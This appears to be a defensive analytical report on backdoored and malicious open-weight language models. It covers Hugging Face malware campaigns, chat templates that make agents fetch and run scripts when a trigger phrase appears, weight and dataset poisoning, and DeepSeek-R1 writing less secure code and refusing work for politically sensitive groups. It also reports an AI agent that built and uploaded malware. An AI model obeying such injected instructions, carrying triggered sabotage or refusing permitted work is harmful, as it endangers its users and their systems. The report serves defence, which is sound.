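Attackers already publish malicious models, and users have downloaded some of them thousands of times. In the confirmed cases, the danger was in code or a chat template packaged with the model, not in the weights.

### Malicious models in use

On November 26, 2026, the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

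The first account hid a Windows program at the end of two model files, in a part that the software running the model ignores. The attacker later changed the chat templates so that the model opens every reply with a command. A user who runs the command starts the program, which steals passwords and gives the attacker remote control of the computer. In the other account's three models, the trigger is a certain everyday phrase in the user's message. When the phrase appears, the template adds a hidden instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had published laboratory tests of this type of attack nine months earlier.

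The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too high because Hugging Face counts downloads, so one person can be counted several times. Also, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), anyone who downloaded the first account's models before November 26 got the program without the instruction that prompts the user to start it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five models by November 29. But that day, Cornelißen (2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*) found an exact copy of one malicious file on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads.

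A larger campaign came to light in October. The security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts, which offered what looked like small test versions of the Qwen2 model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the company's technical account. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. If the user allowed the repository's code to run, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner on their server. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

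Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is about 16 cents for each of the campaign's roughly 32,000 downloads. The company warns that a download does not necessarily mean an infection.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) described the most downloaded fake, a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a similar name and an almost identical description. The copy had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its malware was in a script that users ran to load the model.

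### Why a clean scan is weak evidence about weights

Scanners for model-sharing sites mostly look for dangerous code. Hugging Face uses one that compares the functions in a model file with a list of dangerous ones, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Malspark's scan instead looked for suspicious templates and extra data after the weights. Verma and Patel report in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that an earlier scan by the software company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. That is about one in 2,500, compared with one in 655,000 in Malspark's scan. The two scans looked for different dangers, so the lower rate does not show that the site has become safer.

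Neither kind of scan could find a backdoor in the weights because, as Verma and Patel explain, learned malicious behaviour does not appear in the file as text or functions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the safer SafeTensors format prevents a file from running code when it loads but does not change how the model behaves. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a detector that monitors models while they run, and reports four real malware samples on Hugging Face. Such a detector would probably miss a backdoor that only changes the model's text after a trigger.

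Suppose somebody thinks there is a probability p that a site holds at least one backdoored model, and a scan would find it with probability d. After a scan that finds nothing, the probability should be

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 50% and d is 90%, the probability falls to 9%. If the scan does not examine the weights, d is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

The lack of reported victims is slightly better evidence. If a backdoored agent downloaded malware, somebody might find the malware and trace it back to the model. But an investigator could easily blame a prompt injection, and flaws that a backdoor adds to code would look like ordinary mistakes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that researchers struggle to track where open-weight models spread and how people use them.

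Criminals have good reason to prefer malicious code to backdoored weights. The code runs as soon as the victim loads the model, whereas a backdoor has to wait for its trigger and then produce a payload that something acts on. A spy agency might accept the extra work because a backdoor is harder to find. The work is also getting easier. Dabholkar and colleagues' agents edited weights for less than $30 a run, and *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests whether a general-purpose language model can do so from a plain-language instruction. Attackers already use agents to publish malware. In November 2026, JFrog found an agent that had uploaded fake Llama models containing credential-stealing malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent infected its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, and JFrog found no other victims.

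None of these incidents, nor any real attack described earlier, is a confirmed backdoor in a language model's weights. Mithril Security put its edited GPT-J-6B on a public site, but as a demonstration. Verma and Patel list a 2023 case in which attackers are said to have spread backdoored models through poorly protected storage, but do not identify any model, payload or victim.

The closest candidate comes from Banerjee and Aarne, who report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used to train its R1 model. They report that this text let users bypass R1's safety training, and they call the result a successful backdoor. To confirm that, someone would have to show that R1 was trained on the text and that the prompt used to bypass its safety training fails on a comparable model that was not.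 Otherwise the prompt might be a jailbreak, wording that gets past a model's refusals without changing its weights.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In a disputed case involving the same model, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

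The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the instructions. Some versions added irrelevant details, saying that the code was for a certain kind of organisation, such as a bank, or for one based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 runs in all. They used the downloaded weights, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. Another language model rated the security of each answer. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

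Without added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. One Western open model had a rate of 16%, according to Lawfare. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43% (8.2/19).

That single comparison is fairly weak evidence. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers (50 × 5). If the baseline also rests on 250 answers and all the answers are independent, a gap of 8.2 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four of the 120 altered versions would be expected to show a gap that large even with no real effect. However, CrowdStrike found significant increases for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance increases would be no more likely for those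 subjects than for others. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than the Tibet figure.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. The researchers ran the weights themselves, so the refusals must come from the model.

This behaviour fits the loose form of the backdoor formula, in which an input with property P changes what the model does, but it does not show that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike had no access to R1's training data and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party's values may have led the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this affected unrelated work. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment.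 The change was also small, which counts against sabotage, since more than seven in ten answers to the Tibet prompts still had no serious flaws. However, a careful saboteur might want a low rate of flaws. Examining the training data or an earlier checkpoint could settle whether the behaviour was planted. Either way, a company writing software for one of these groups should avoid the model.

### What governments have tested

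In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government asked its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess foreign models, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models have mostly tested other things.

| Model | What the evaluation tested |
|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking of agents, jailbreaks, political narratives |
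| Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability and censorship |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, hijacking of agents, refusal of dangerous requests |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, and refusals |

The hijacking tests come closest to testing for backdoors, but they measure prompt injection. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. A model with a backdoor could get the same result, because its trigger would not be among the 31. None of the benchmarks in the assessment searches for a planted trigger.

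The UK's AI Security Institute joined CAISI for the Kimi K3 tests, and their joint report covers only cyberattacks and safeguards (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Either government may have looked for backdoors without publishing the results.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that the presence of backdoors is measurable and should be part of US testing standards. This is only partly right, because a laboratory can measure only the kinds of backdoor that its scanner detects. A standard based on such measurements would be worth having, but it could not certify that a model has no backdoors.

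An evaluation also covers only the files that the evaluators ran. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and tested an 8-bit version. Someone who runs a stranger's 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 is using weights that CAISI has not tested.

### How users choose models

A few base models account for much of the use of open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. A backdoor planted in one of the leading releases would therefore reach far more people than one planted in an average model.

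These base models are far outnumbered by their altered versions. By some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumber contributions from the major US providers combined, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Each alteration adds another person or company that users must trust. Suppose a model passes through its maker, a company that fine-tunes it, a volunteer who removes its refusals and another who compresses it. If each has an independent 1% chance of adding something harmful, the chance that the final file contains something harmful is 3.9% (1 − 0.99^4).

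"Uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the refusals, deserve particular suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored in July 2026. These were about 0.2% of the models that Malspark later scanned, yet attackers had marketed all five of the malicious ones as uncensored. This implies that an uncensored model was roughly 500 times as likely to be malicious as a model picked at random. The counts come from different months, and five cases are too few for a precise ratio, but uncensored models were clearly more likely to be malicious. People who want such a model can't get it from the original maker, so they are used to downloading from strangers.

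Attackers also reuse names that people trust or expect. The fakes described above used the names of Qwen2, Llama and OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to ThreatRoundup, one of the accounts that Malspark found had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon. The copy of Privacy Filter had about 80 times as many downloads as Malspark's five models combined.

### Seven pipelines against the five conditions

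The table applies the five conditions to seven common ways of building a product on a language model. The entries are judgements based on the experiments and incidents described so far.

| Pipeline | Planting | Adoption | Survival | Activation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's official weights, tuned on private data | Hard: needs an insider, a break-in or poisoned pretraining data | Very likely: many organisations use the same few models | Likely, unless the private data contain the trigger | Uncertain: the attacker doesn't know each user's work | Large in total, because one backdoor reaches many users |
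| Re-uploaded derivative | Easy: the attacker can test a private copy | Low for a new account, higher with a borrowed name | Likely: many users run the file as it is | Varies with the user's harness | High if the user gives an agent full permissions |
| Third-party adapter or merge | Easy: 25 examples were enough for one adapter | Low: the victim must use the right base model | Certain for an unchanged adapter, mixed for a merge | Likely if the model reads text from strangers | Depends on the job, such as filtering prompts |
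| Public dataset | Uncertain: about 100 examples can be enough, but the attacker can't test the result | Uncertain: the victim must choose the dataset and keep the poison | Likely if this is the last training | Uncertain, unless the trigger is a common topic | Unknown to the attacker in advance |
| Agent tuned on web-collected traces | Possible: the injection must first fool the teacher | Unknown: the teacher must visit the attacker's page | Likely if this is the last training | Likely if the agent returns to the same sites | High: such agents have tools |
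| Outsourced tuning | Easy: the contractor controls the whole run | Almost certain: the customer has paid for the model | Almost certain if nobody trains it further | Likely: the contractor may know the customer's files | High, but the customer knows whom to suspect |
| API tuning | Possible through a data supplier, easy for the provider | Almost certain once the data are in the job | Almost certain: tuning is usually the last stage | Depends on who uses the product | Limited by what the product allows the model to do |

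Outsourced tuning is the most exposed pipeline if the contractor is dishonest, because none of the first three conditions would stop the contractor from planting a backdoor. Customers can at least choose contractors with something to lose. An attacker using an anonymous account on a sharing site risks only having the account deleted, and Pluto Security's case shows how quickly an attacker can replace it.

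The most credible attack by a stranger is to re-upload a modified copy of a model. The attacker needs write access to a copy of the weights but no control over the software that runs them, as *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* assumes. The main obstacle is getting people to use the copy, and the download counts above show that attackers can overcome it. So far they have delivered code and templates this way, but altered weights would have reached the same users just as easily.

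The maker's official weights are the safest choice against an outsider. The evidence that pretraining attacks can survive all later training comes from attacks with about half a million poisoned documents, and an insider has to get past the developer's own controls. Their safety also depends on the site that hosts them. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). An intruder who could write to the site's storage could replace a famous model without taking over its publisher's account. Checking the file against a hash that the maker publishes elsewhere would expose the change.

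The exposure of agents tuned on web-collected traces is the hardest to judge. Boisvert and colleagues showed that every step of the attack can work, but nobody has measured how often a teacher model visits an attacker's page while collecting traces. If this is common, the pipeline would be more exposed than one built on a re-uploaded derivative, because a developer can end up with a backdoored agent without downloading anything from a stranger.

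The rows for public datasets and API tuning describe much the same risk. A company that uploads a poisoned dataset to a tuning service gets the same backdoor as if it had trained the model itself, but may not be able to examine the weights afterwards. Hosted tuning removes the risk of using a stranger's checkpoint, as long as the provider got the base model from its maker. OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning pushes customers towards open-weight models, where they have to check where the model came from themselves.

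### How tool access raises the payoff

If a model can only write text, a person or another program must act on its payload. The first of Malspark's two campaigns depended on a user copying a command from the model's reply and running it. The second targeted agents that can run commands themselves, so the user only had to ask an ordinary question. Its hidden instruction would have had little effect without such an agent.

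Fogel and colleagues saw the same escalation when they moved from factual questions to two real agent programs, BrowserUse (which operates a web browser) and OpenHands (which writes software). Altered templates led to stolen credentials and poisoned code. NIST reports similar harm from prompt injection in simulations, where hijacked DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and revealed login details.

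Asking a person to approve each command helps less than it seems to, because the payload can return. Suppose a backdoor produces a malicious command on five occasions. These chances of somebody running the command are invented:

| Setting | Chance each time | Chance of at least one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, user must copy the command | 2% | 10% |
| Agent that asks for approval | 20% | 67% |
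| Agent that runs commands freely | 100% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that the five occasions are independent. In practice, approval should work somewhat better than calculated, because a user who recognises the first command as an attack would stop using the model, though it would work worse for a user who approves commands out of habit.

Permissions matter as much as the ability to run commands. An agent that works in an isolated copy of one project, with no stored passwords and no general internet access, can damage that project but has little to steal. The same model running on a developer's own computer could reach every account the developer is logged in to. Operators can restrict permissions without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, which is a great advantage when no scan can determine that.

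### The cheapest way to break each chain

An attack fails if any one of the five conditions fails, so a defender can choose the cheapest to prevent.

| Pipeline | Cheapest measure | Condition it breaks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's official weights | Let the agent contact only approved network addresses | Payoff | Flawed code and bad advice |
| Re-uploaded derivative | Download the maker's release and compress it yourself | Adoption | A backdoor in the maker's release |
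| Adapter or merge | Compare the model with and without the adapter, and leave unknown parents out of a merge | Adoption | A payload on tasks that the comparison leaves out |
| Public dataset | Search the example responses for outside addresses and unexpected commands | Planting | Payloads without a recognisable text |
| Web-collected traces | Block the teacher's requests to unlisted addresses, and discard every recording that contains one | Planting | Harmful actions on listed sites |
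| Outsourced tuning | Obtain the data and code, and repeat the training | Adoption | Poison that the contractor left in the data |
| API tuning | Search the data before uploading them | Planting | Subtle poison, and tampering by the provider |

Most of these measures take an engineer a few hours. Repeating a contractor's training is the exception, though it is still cheap for a small adapter. For a long reinforcement learning run, it might double the bill, and a customer who can't afford that should restrict the model's permissions instead.

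Of the options in the table, compressing a model yourself probably gives the most protection for the effort. The user relies on a standard program instead of an unknown volunteer, and knows where the resulting file came from. Compression can still activate a payload if the model's maker designed the weights for that, so the user should test the compressed version. Similarly, people who want an uncensored model can remove the refusals from an official release themselves.

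A list of approved addresses would help in all seven pipelines, because stealing data and downloading malware both require a connection to the attacker. The list has to be narrow, because the attacker in the November campaign stored the agents' script on somebody else's hacked website, and JFrog's case involved stolen data sent back through Hugging Face, a site that many companies working with models would approve. The list would not stop the kind of insecure code CrowdStrike measured, which causes harm only after the company has put it into its own product. The company has to review that code as carefully as it would review a stranger's.
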